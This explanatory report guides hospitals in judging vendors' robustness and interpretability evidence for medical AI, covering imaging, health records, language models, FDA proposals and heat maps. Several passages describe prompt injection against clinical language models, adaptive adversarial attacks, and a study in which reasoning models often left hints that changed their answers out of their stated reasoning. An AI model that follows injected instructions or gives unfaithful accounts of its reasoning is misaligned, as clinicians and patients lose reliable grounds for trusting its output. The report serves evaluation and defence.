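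Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that the outputs of foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, still varied with the scanner, although these models were supposed to solve that problem. For other kinds of image, *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that a new scanner reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings. The losses were worst on MRI, moderate on X-rays and minimal on CT.

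*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), a test set for prostate cancer, compares artificial changes with a real one. Pathologists grade prostate tumours by their growth pattern, and the distinction between pattern 3 and pattern 4 can determine whether a patient is treated or only monitored regularly. Ebbert and Della Corte cut nine slides, from nine patients at one hospital, into 2,770 patches and ran seven foundation models on them. A simple classifier then assigned each patch the pattern of the most similar training patches.

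The classifier was right 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the model, when it had seen other patches from the same slide, and 47% to 60% of the time when it had not. Ebbert and Della Corte also altered the patches in seven ways, including noise, rotation and shifts in colour. On unseen slides, shifting the colours lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3 percentage points, and removing colour altogether lowered it by up to 4. Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 points when the models moved to a new patient's slide, even with no alteration. A vendor that had tested only colour changes could therefore have honestly reported that its model was robust.

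The models' internal representations also strongly reflected which slide an image came from, and the models could use this information as a shortcut. With nine slides to choose from, a classifier identified the right one for a patch 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. It still did well on greyscale images, so altering the images reveals this problem but does not fix it.

Nine slides is a small sample, however. The median slide scored roughly 70% to 80%, well above the averages, so a few very hard slides probably account for much of the drop. HistoEncoder, the model with the best results, was also the only one that received larger patches, so its lead may come from the wider view rather than from its training on prostate tissue. The paper also lists a 20.2-point gap for a model called Virchow2, but the two accuracies it reports differ by 24.6 points. Hospitals should redo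 such subtractions in vendors' reports, since each takes only a minute.

### Missing data in health records

Testers can stress a tool that reads health records by deleting entries, just as they add grain to images. For example, a tester might remove the lactate results from complete records and check whether a sepsis model still meets its limit.

Deleting values at random is simple to program but usually makes the test too easy. In real records, a value is often missing for a reason. Nobody may have ordered a lactate test because the patient looked well, or the laboratory's computer may have been down, losing a whole night's results. A model may have learned to treat a missing lactate result as a good sign, which works in the first case but is dangerous in the second. The stress test should therefore copy the gaps that occur in the hospital's own records, including the failure of an entire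 data feed.

The tester should also check how the tool behaves when data are missing. Some software fills an empty field with a normal value. A sepsis model built that way would show a low risk during a laboratory outage, with no sign of a fault, and an error message would be much safer.

### Reworded and contradictory text

A referral letter and a patient's own account can describe the same illness in very different words. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested how such differences affect seven language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek. They wrote 240 cases, 40 for each of six types of change, and ran each case twice, first as a tidy summary and then in its altered form. The changes were irrelevant detail, everyday wording, emotional language, a jumbled order of events,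 a patient who contradicts the findings, and a different patient background.

The seven models performed almost identically on the tidy versions of the cases, with five getting 39 of 40 right on a task about clinical urgency. Their results differed more when the patient's account conflicted with the evidence, as when a patient denies drinking but blood tests point to alcohol-related liver damage. GPT-5 reversed nine of the judgements it had got right on the tidy versions, a flip rate of 27%, while DeepSeek's flip rate was 6%. Shen and colleagues suspect that training a model to be agreeable makes it defer to the patient, though their experiment did not test the cause.

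A version of the small model Qwen3-8B with extra medical training did worst, reversing half of its correct judgements (14 of 28). The same model without that training had a flip rate of 27%, so a vendor's claim that its model is "medically fine-tuned" is no evidence of robustness. Results for one model also did not carry over to another. With emotional language, GPT-5's score for extracting clinical information fell by 39%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 40%. A vendor that replaces the language model inside its product therefore needs to repeat the test. Newer models have already replaced several of the seven tested.

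A flip rate counts only the answers that were right to begin with, so a model with a higher flip rate can still end up with more correct answers. For example, a model that gets 36 of 40 cases right and then reverses six of them has a flip rate of 17% and still has 30 correct answers. A model that gets 20 of the 40 right and reverses one has a flip rate of 5% but only 19 correct answers.

Shen and colleagues believe they found a real case of this in a Qwen model that its developers had compressed to run on smaller computers. The model had the lowest flip rate on the urgency task, under 3%, but extracted clinical information very poorly from cluttered text. The warning is sound, but the example is weaker than they suggest. The model initially got 39 of 40 urgency cases right, so its low flip rate there reflects accuracy. Its weakness appeared on a different task, whose score also penalises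 long-winded answers.

Deleting text can also change the correct answer. If the tester removes a patient's penicillin allergy from a note, a model's answer cannot be expected to include it. The correct response may instead be a question about allergies, and the scoring has to allow for that.

The answer format can affect a test's result as much as the wording of the question. Early in 2026, a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, drew wide attention by finding that the tool recommended care that was too slow in 52% of emergencies. According to the abstract on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* page, clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage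 failure*, pointed out that the 52% came from four of the 60 cases, the only ones with an unambiguous emergency label. The tool answered 33 of the 64 variants of those cases wrongly.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original cases to six other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. When the models had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test, they underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17% of answers. With a patient-style version of the same cases, the rate was 50% when the models answered in their own words and 21% when they had to choose a letter. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scale counted as care within 24 to 48 hours.

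Free text was sometimes the easier format. In a smaller experiment by the same team, three of five models recognised a severe asthma attack in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a lettered answer, but in every run when they wrote freely. A hospital should therefore discount any test that used a different answer format from the one its staff will see.

### Deliberate attacks

All of these tests imitate accidental changes. In an adversarial test, the tester instead searches for the change that does the most harm. For an image model, this is a pattern of tiny pixel changes, often invisible to a radiologist, that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Random noise of the same strength would rarely have this effect.

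Samuel Finlayson and colleagues brought the issue to a wide medical audience in 2019 with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, an article in Science. They had already fooled three medical image classifiers, including one that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Their main argument was that, because American insurers pay according to diagnoses and test results, some claimants would have a financial reason to alter the images if an insurer used AI to check claims.

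An attacker who wants to tamper with an X-ray generally needs access to the image before the tool reads it. Language models are easier to reach because patients and outside clinics write some of the text these models process. An attacker can hide instructions for the model in an ordinary-looking document, which is called prompt injection. Hospitals can limit who may alter or submit images and text, but this protects the tool without measuring its robustness.

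Adversarial test results depend heavily on how hard the tester tried. Suppose a vendor adds a filter that removes a known attack pattern, reruns the old attack and reports that the tool now resists 95% of attempts. An attacker who knows about the filter would look for a pattern that passes through it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image models and found that seven worked largely by hiding the information that standard attacks use to find a harmful change. Attacks designed for those seven defeated six completely and one partly, which showed that their good results in earlier tests were due mostly to weak attacks.

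Repeated attempts have a similar effect, even if none of them is clever. A tool that withstands a single attempt 70% of the time withstands five independent attempts in a row only 17% of the time.

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built an automated tester that adapts to a model's answers. It takes a medical question that the model has answered correctly and alters it for up to five rounds, basing each new alteration on the model's latest answer. Most of the models had comfortably passed the fixed exam, but under adaptive testing nearly all of them answered incorrectly on the large majority of questions they had previously got right.

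The models are from the same period as OpenAI's o3, so the exact rates do not apply to current products. They also do not predict how often a model fails in ordinary use, because few doctors deliberately try to mislead a model over five rounds. But a good result on a fixed test gives only an upper limit on robustness, and the true level may be much lower.

### What a certificate guarantees

A mathematical certificate avoids the contest between attackers and defenders. It proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, whichever attack somebody invents next. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put on a firm footing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most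 common answer. That answer is certain to stay the same for any alteration smaller than the radius R:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

- R is the certified radius. To compare an alteration with it, square the change in every pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.
- σ (sigma) is the strength of the added noise, measured as its standard deviation.
- p₁ is the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. The software estimates it from the copies and uses a cautious low value.
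- p₂ is the probability of the next most common answer, for which the software uses a cautious high value.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.95 becomes 1.645 and 0.05 becomes −1.645.

Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise has a σ of 0.25, and the X-ray tool answers "collapsed lung" on 95% of noisy copies and "no collapse" on 5%. Then R is 0.125 × 3.29, or about 0.41. An attacker could use all of this on one pixel, changing it by 41% of the brightness range, or spread it over the whole image without changing the answer in either case.

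A new scanner might make the whole image slightly brighter. On a small image of 224 by 224 pixels, raising every pixel by one step on a 256-step grey scale produces a total change of 0.88, more than twice the certified radius. No radiologist could see the difference. The tool may well handle it, but the certificate does not cover a change this large. A real scanner change also affects contrast, sharpness and noise across the image, so it falls much further outside the certified radius.

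Raising σ would enlarge the radius if the model's answers stayed equally consistent. But noise with a σ of 0.25 is already strong, and more would hide the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. Researchers have also built certificates for simple changes such as rotation. These certificates need an exact mathematical description of the change, and nobody has one that covers every scanner a hospital might buy.

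A certificate guarantees only that the tool's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. It also covers only the smoothed version of the tool, so it does not apply if the vendor sells the faster, unsmoothed one.

### Tools that accept any input

The X-ray tool takes one kind of image and gives one of two answers, but a chatbot or note-writing tool accepts anything a person can type. Twenty symptoms that are each present or absent give over a million combinations, even before counting differences in wording, order and earlier messages. A tester can estimate the average error rate from a random sample of ordinary questions, but will probably miss rare, dangerous combinations.

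The FDA addressed this problem on August 18, 2026, in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency accepts that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing across a representative sample. The agency is considering a competency-based approach inspired by how doctors qualify. Examiners test doctors on a range of skills, rather than on every possible patient, and then watch them work.

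The FDA's proposal has two stages before a product goes on sale. The first, benchmarking, is a set of reusable laboratory tests. According to the law firm WSGR, these would cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability, meaning whether the device keeps its abilities across the conditions it is likely to encounter. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, nine within these areas and one for tools that act on their own. The robustness element covers repeated runs of the same question, paraphrases, changes in the order of information and long conversations. Another element covers attempts to push the tool beyond its purpose, including prompt injection, and a tool also fails this element if it refuses too often.

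The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check the device in realistic use. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists options ranging from running the device on stored patient data to a prospective study. In both stages, the FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the language model inside it. This matters to a hospital because a vendor may quote a well-known model's exam scores, although the vendor's own instructions, filters and document searches can change how that model behaves.

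The comparison with doctors is imperfect because an exam relies on human abilities tending to go together. A doctor who recognises an emergency in a tidy summary will usually recognise it in a rambling one. The models that Shen and colleagues tested did almost equally well on tidy cases but diverged on other forms of them, so a pass on one form was poor evidence about the others. The FDA's robustness element addresses this only for the changes that testers include. Still, nobody has a method for testing every input, and a planned sample of skills is better than a single exam score.

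Lenz's more practical objection is that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set its acceptance criteria, which Lenz thinks should be settled before choosing methods of assessment. Without those criteria, a benchmark produces a score but no pass or fail. The FDA also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours this because it would save manufacturers money and catch failures that no test before sale could predict. Hospitals have reason to be warier, since some of those failures would happen to their patients.

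The FDA states that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it changes nothing for now. Covington estimates in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take several months or years. The comment period ended on October 19 and drew more than 500 submissions, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

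A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of them generative. Innolitics disagrees, pointing to a patient follow-up tool from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc describes the tool as using a language model for conversation but following a fixed medical protocol underneath, so the dispute may be about what counts as generative. Either way, a hospital that uses generative AI today will rarely find an FDA review of it, but can still use the ten elements as a checklist.

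### Language models as judges

Testing a generative tool at scale produces thousands of free-text answers that must be graded. Vendors increasingly use a second language model, called an AI judge, to score each answer against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on how well these judges work.

Automated judges are good at noticing false additions but poor at noticing omissions. In one study that the article cites, eight judge designs detected added or altered content well but did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In another, judges that had to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Results also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing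 tools, rewording those instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9% to 79%.

A high rate of agreement with doctors can hide an AI judge's failures, just as high accuracy can hide a test's missed cases when a disease is rare. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge agrees with doctors on 95 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones, so a hospital should ask for the judge's sensitivity to unsafe answers. Using several judges may not help, because they may miss the same errors. In a test on a paediatric system, panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge.

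The problem gets worse when the vendor also uses the judge to improve the product. If the judge doesn't detect missing follow-up instructions, and the vendor keeps whichever version scores highest, the product can omit them more often while its score rises. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want independent clinicians to compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development, without knowing which version wrote which answer.

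The FDA's paper would allow language models as graders if they meet the same standard of independence as human experts. Innolitics welcomes this and suggests that experts might label 1,000 reports and have a model grade the other 9,000. That saves a lot of expert time, and it is reasonable if the experts also check a random sample of the reports the model passed. However, of 49 healthcare studies in a review that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, 13 had no human expert validate the model's grading, and the others used a median of three experts.

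### Questions about a vendor's stress-test report

A hospital that receives a stress-test report can work through these questions with a radiologist or other clinical user.

- Did the vendor test the version, settings and answer format that the hospital will use? For a generative tool, this includes the underlying language model and the vendor's instructions to it.
- How did the vendor choose the changes and their severity? For the X-ray tool, ask for 20 altered images and let a radiologist judge whether they resemble a bad day on the ward.
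- Did the vendor write down the acceptance limit before it saw the results?
- How many answers were right before each change, and how many became wrong or became right after it? The report should give these counts separately for patients with and without the condition.
- Did the original cases come from patients and hospitals outside the training data? If not, even the result before any change may be too good.
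- If the report covers attacks, did the testers know about the tool's defences, and how many attempts did they make per case?
- If the report includes a certificate, what is the largest change it covers, in terms that a radiologist can picture, and for what share of images was the certified answer also correct?
- Who graded free-text answers? If a language model did, how many of the answers that clinicians rated unsafe did it pass?
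- Which tests did the tool fail? A report without a single failure suggests that the vendor stopped raising the severity too early.

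## Whether interpretability can replace robustness evidence

A vendor that hasn't considered that chest drains might mislead its model will never run a stress test for them. Interpretability seems to offer a way around this problem, because a hospital that could see what a model relies on could spot a shortcut before it failed, without guessing which patients or machines would expose it. A few hours spent studying what the X-ray tool relies on might then replace a direct test, which requires 5,000 X-rays per scanner model.

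The argument that interpretability can replace robustness evidence is most convincing for a model that people can read in full. For example, a sepsis score might add two points for a fever, two for low blood pressure and three if a doctor has ordered a lactate test. A hospital that orders the test for every admission can see that all its patients will start with three points, and can predict without any patient data that the score will raise too many alerts.

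Most image models are far too large to read like this, so vendors supply explanations instead. An explanation can replace a test only if it accurately reflects how the model works, reveals shortcuts that nobody suspected and leads clinicians to act differently. Researchers have tested all three conditions.

### How heat maps and feature scores work

A readable model, such as a points score, a short decision tree or a set of curves (one for each measurement), needs no separate explanation because a person with enough time could work out its answer by hand. A post hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to a finished model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a network with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, so a post hoc method was their only practical way to explain it.

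For images, the usual post hoc explanation is a heat map. The simplest kind measures, for each pixel, how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If a model computes its score from two pixels, a and b, as 3a + b, a change in a has three times the effect of the same change in b, so a looks hotter on the map. In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the software has to repeat the calculation for every image.

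Grad-CAM, a popular method, works with larger areas. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes the steps. One of the network's last layers produces a set of grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The software weights each grid by the pattern's effect on the score for the diagnosis, adds the grids together and discards negative values. It then rescales the resulting map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to cover the X-ray. Because of the rescaling, a map can have a bright red spot even when the evidence for the diagnosis was weak.

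SHAP is a common interpretability method for tools that use health records. It divides a prediction among the patient's measurements. Suppose a sepsis model predicts an average risk of 10%, and a risk of 34% for a patient with high lactate and a fever. Given only the lactate result, it would predict 22%, and given only the temperature, 14%. Lactate adds 12 percentage points if the software includes it before the temperature and 20 if after, so its SHAP value is the average, 16. The fever adds 4 or 12 points, so its value is 8. The two values sum to 24 points, the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average.

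With dozens of measurements, there are too many possible orders to try them all, so the software estimates the SHAP values. It must also fill in any measurement it treats as unknown, typically with values from other patients, and choosing different patients can change the SHAP values. Even an exact SHAP value describes only the model's arithmetic. Lactate would get the same 16 points whether the model had learned something about sepsis or about doctors' test-ordering habits.

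### Shortcuts that explanations helped to find

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model can therefore improve its predictions by identifying the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined cases. The trained model reached 0.931 on the same cases, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. At the third system, in Indiana, it reached 0.815.

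Another network was more than 99.9% accurate at telling which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from. Heat maps highlighted one of the clues, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, confirmed a similar suspicion by experiment. They copied the approach of early COVID-19 models, whose developers had taken positive X-rays from publications and websites and negative ones from a single American hospital. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heat maps often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared this with swapping random patches of the same size. The model's odds that the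 negative patient had COVID-19 rose about a million-fold when that patient's X-ray carried the marker from the positive image.

Their study also contains the best argument against relying on tests alone. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals as well as the original ones. A shortcut based on such features would keep working at the new hospitals, so an external test would not expose it. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about collapsed lungs. Hospitals everywhere treat them with chest drains, so a model that detects drains could do well at every test site and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

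Explanations have exposed shortcuts in health records too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. The model might be accurate for years and then fail because the hospital changed its chaplaincy service. Tests of scanners or laboratory data would not cover that change.

In the COVID-19 study, however, the researchers already knew from the external test on Spanish X-rays that something was wrong. They then used heat maps to find a possible cause and confirmed it by swapping the markers. The pneumonia study also shows how a heat map can make a shortcut look simpler than it is. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 areas and found that, on average, any one of about 36 was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Masking the metal token would therefore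 have removed the most obvious hot spot but left the shortcut in place.

### Heat maps that don't match the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones, which destroyed its abilities, and drew the maps again. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could learn nothing useful about how images relate to labels. A map that reflects what the model has learned should change considerably in both tests.

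Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and the borders of the lungs, which a radiologist could easily mistake for medical reasoning. Integrated Gradients maps also looked much the same after scrambling, even though their underlying values had changed, so inspecting maps by eye is a poor check.

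*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task. Both simple gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on images constructed to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. The failure in 2018 therefore doesn't rule out a method for every use. But a method that passes on one task may fail on another, so a vendor needs to run the test on its own model and its own kind of image. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a 2026 study of brain scans, ran the scrambling test on its own model for all 47 test patients and treated it as a minimum requirement.

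*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' markings of ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, and it outlined two findings better than the comparison radiologists did. On average, though, its hottest point fell inside the correct area 29.4% less often than the point those radiologists chose.

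One of the ten findings, support devices, is especially relevant to the X-ray tool because it includes tubes and lines. The network detected these devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. A map with no heat on the chest drain is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the drain.

Resolution is part of the problem. Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. On an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, each cell covers almost 3 centimetres, while the air around a partly collapsed lung may form a rim only a few millimetres wide. Some of the study's analyses included only 11 collapsed lungs, too few to conclude much about that condition.

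When a map highlights the wrong place, the hospital still can't tell whether the model or the map has failed. Saporta and colleagues point out that the model may be using a shortcut that the map correctly displays, or the model may be sound and the map wrong. In the second case, a hospital that trusted the map would reject a good product.

The opposite error, in which the heat map looks fine but the model gets worse, is more dangerous. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) made subtle changes to chest X-rays and ran them through a research prototype from a commercial vendor. The prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6%, but its heat maps stayed the same. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of images and identified the altered ones less than 44.8% of the time. Hospital staff would have had no warning from either the image or the heat map.

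Different methods can also highlight different parts of the same image. The 2026 study *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* drew 15 heat maps of one pneumonia case with variants of two related techniques. Several concentrated on the cloudy patch in the lower lung, while others placed much of their highlighting on normal anatomy and the background. A vendor that chooses its method after seeing the maps can pick whichever makes its model look best, so a buyer should ask which methods the vendor tried.

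### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

In the COVID-19 study, the researchers knew that the training images came from different sources, so they knew what kind of shortcut to look for. A hospital often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations still help in that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They deliberately trained faulty models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the training images for one category, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. They counted a model as faulty only if making the same change to a new image switched the model's answer to that category more than 85% of the time.

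Heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. They also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not rely on it. On ordinary images without the tag, the maps did not reliably distinguish a faulty model from a sound one. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it, because it has no obvious location for a map to highlight.

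The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty models.

| Explanation | Not warned about possible shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Score for a named concept, such as "tag" | 3 | 2 |

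The explanations made people more hesitant, which has some value. But only those who received both a warning and the concept scores leaned towards rejecting the model, and somebody has to name a concept before it can be scored. The participants were judging dogs, so radiologists might do better with X-rays, but they might also do worse, since a heatmap that highlights a plausible spot on a lung is easier to rationalise than one that highlights the background of a dog photo.

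*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation. The score can show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but a hospital still needs a person or program that will detect the shortcut from the explanation.

Testing the data directly can be easier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses small models that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If sharpness alone separates the COVID-19 cases from the others better than chance, a diagnostic model could learn to use it. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.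 The method covers only shortcuts somebody builds a detector for, but a vendor can run it on its training images without showing them to the hospital.

Sometimes looking through the images is enough to find differences that a model could use. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They noticed only when they looked through the images themselves that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored one set with black and white reversed.

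### What clinicians do with an explanation

Even a correct explanation protects patients only if somebody acts on it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of this. In a randomised study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, and about half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of those predictions. The AI was deliberately biased in three of the six cases.

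| Condition | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore did not establish any benefit, though the interval includes one as large as almost two-thirds of the loss. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, so they were not especially obscure.

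These were written cases in an online survey, and the participants were not radiologists. Radiologists might recognise a misplaced hot spot sooner. But other clinicians also use collapsed-lung tools, particularly at night, and they are the most likely to depend on them.

Later research has not overturned the result. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The additional gain with the heat map was not statistically significant. In another, researchers randomly gave each of 118 people one of three kinds of explanation. Those who received counterfactuals, altered images that would have led the model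 to a different answer, reported better understanding and more trust than the others. However, the participants weren't clinicians, and greater trust helps only when the model is right.

Many favourable results don't address faulty models. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but every piece of advice in the experiment was correct, so a hospital could not infer how its staff would respond to bad advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer to a useful design. In that study, physicians unknowingly saw shuffled reasons attached to the AI's insulin doses, but in only 10 cases.

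### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in prose that is much easier to follow than a heat map, but the explanation is another output of the model and may leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. In the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

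Newer models have replaced both, so a hospital should not apply those rates to a product it buys today. It can still run the same experiment. If a triage assistant recommends urgent care, a tester can add a line saying that a colleague considers the case routine. If the recommendation then changes and the stated reasons don't mention the colleague, the explanation is incomplete. For a tool that summarises records, a link from each statement to its supporting sentence is more useful than an account of the model's reasoning, because a clinician can check the link.

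Other researchers try to read a model's internal signals instead of asking it for reasons. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal et al., 2024) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the tangled signals inside an image model into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. A language model then describes the features in words. If one feature represented chest drains, a developer could switch it off and see whether the tool still found collapsed lungs. This could become a good way to look for unsuspected shortcuts. At present it suits developers more than hospitals because it needs access to the model's internals. It could also miss a shortcut if nobody can name the feature that represents it.

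### The dispute over readable models

Because of the weaknesses of post hoc explanations, some researchers recommend using readable models instead, and others recommend relying on clinical validation.

Rudin (2018) argues for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main point is that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. Users can't tell which explanations are wrong. She also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, especially for structured data such as laboratory results and diagnoses.

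*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively, often in intensive care. But using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. In a readable model, doctors could find the asthma term and remove it, even though keeping it would have improved the model's score on a test using past patients.

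Rudin's position is harder to apply to X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Her research group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and base the answer on the similarity, which is closer to how a radiologist might justify a diagnosis. But a network can match two patches because they share a scanner's texture, when the radiologist assumes that they share a disease.

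In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against relying on explanations. They observe that a heat map shows only a location, so the reader has to guess what the model found there. If the hot area contains a lung border, a rib and part of a drain, a doctor who expects a collapsed lung will tend to assume that the model used the lung border. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers examine a model's overall behaviour, but consider them unfit to justify decisions about individual patients. To justify those, they recommend thorough validation on patients from inside and outside the original hospital. *To explain or not to explain* describes a similar view among some healthcare professionals, who care more about proven performance than about how a system reached its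 output.

The best reply to the validation argument comes from the asthma and chest drain examples, in which the shortcut also works on the validation patients. Ghassemi and her co-authors could answer that a better-designed validation would separate patients with drains from those without. That is true, but somebody has to think of separating them, and an explanation may prompt the idea.

A hospital's choice depends on the type of tool. If a vendor offers an unreadable model for sepsis or readmission, the hospital can ask for a comparison with a readable one on the same patients. If the two perform about equally well, the readable one is the better purchase because staff can anticipate some of its failures. For X-rays, the hospital will rarely have a readable alternative of similar quality, so it has to rely more on validation. Rudin's approach still requires validation, since even a clear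 points score can be inaccurate.

### Why a true explanation doesn't limit the error rate

Even if the vendor could accurately explain every output, the hospital still wouldn't know how often the tool would be wrong on its own patients. A heat map describes how a model behaves at or very near one input, and two models can behave identically there and differently elsewhere.

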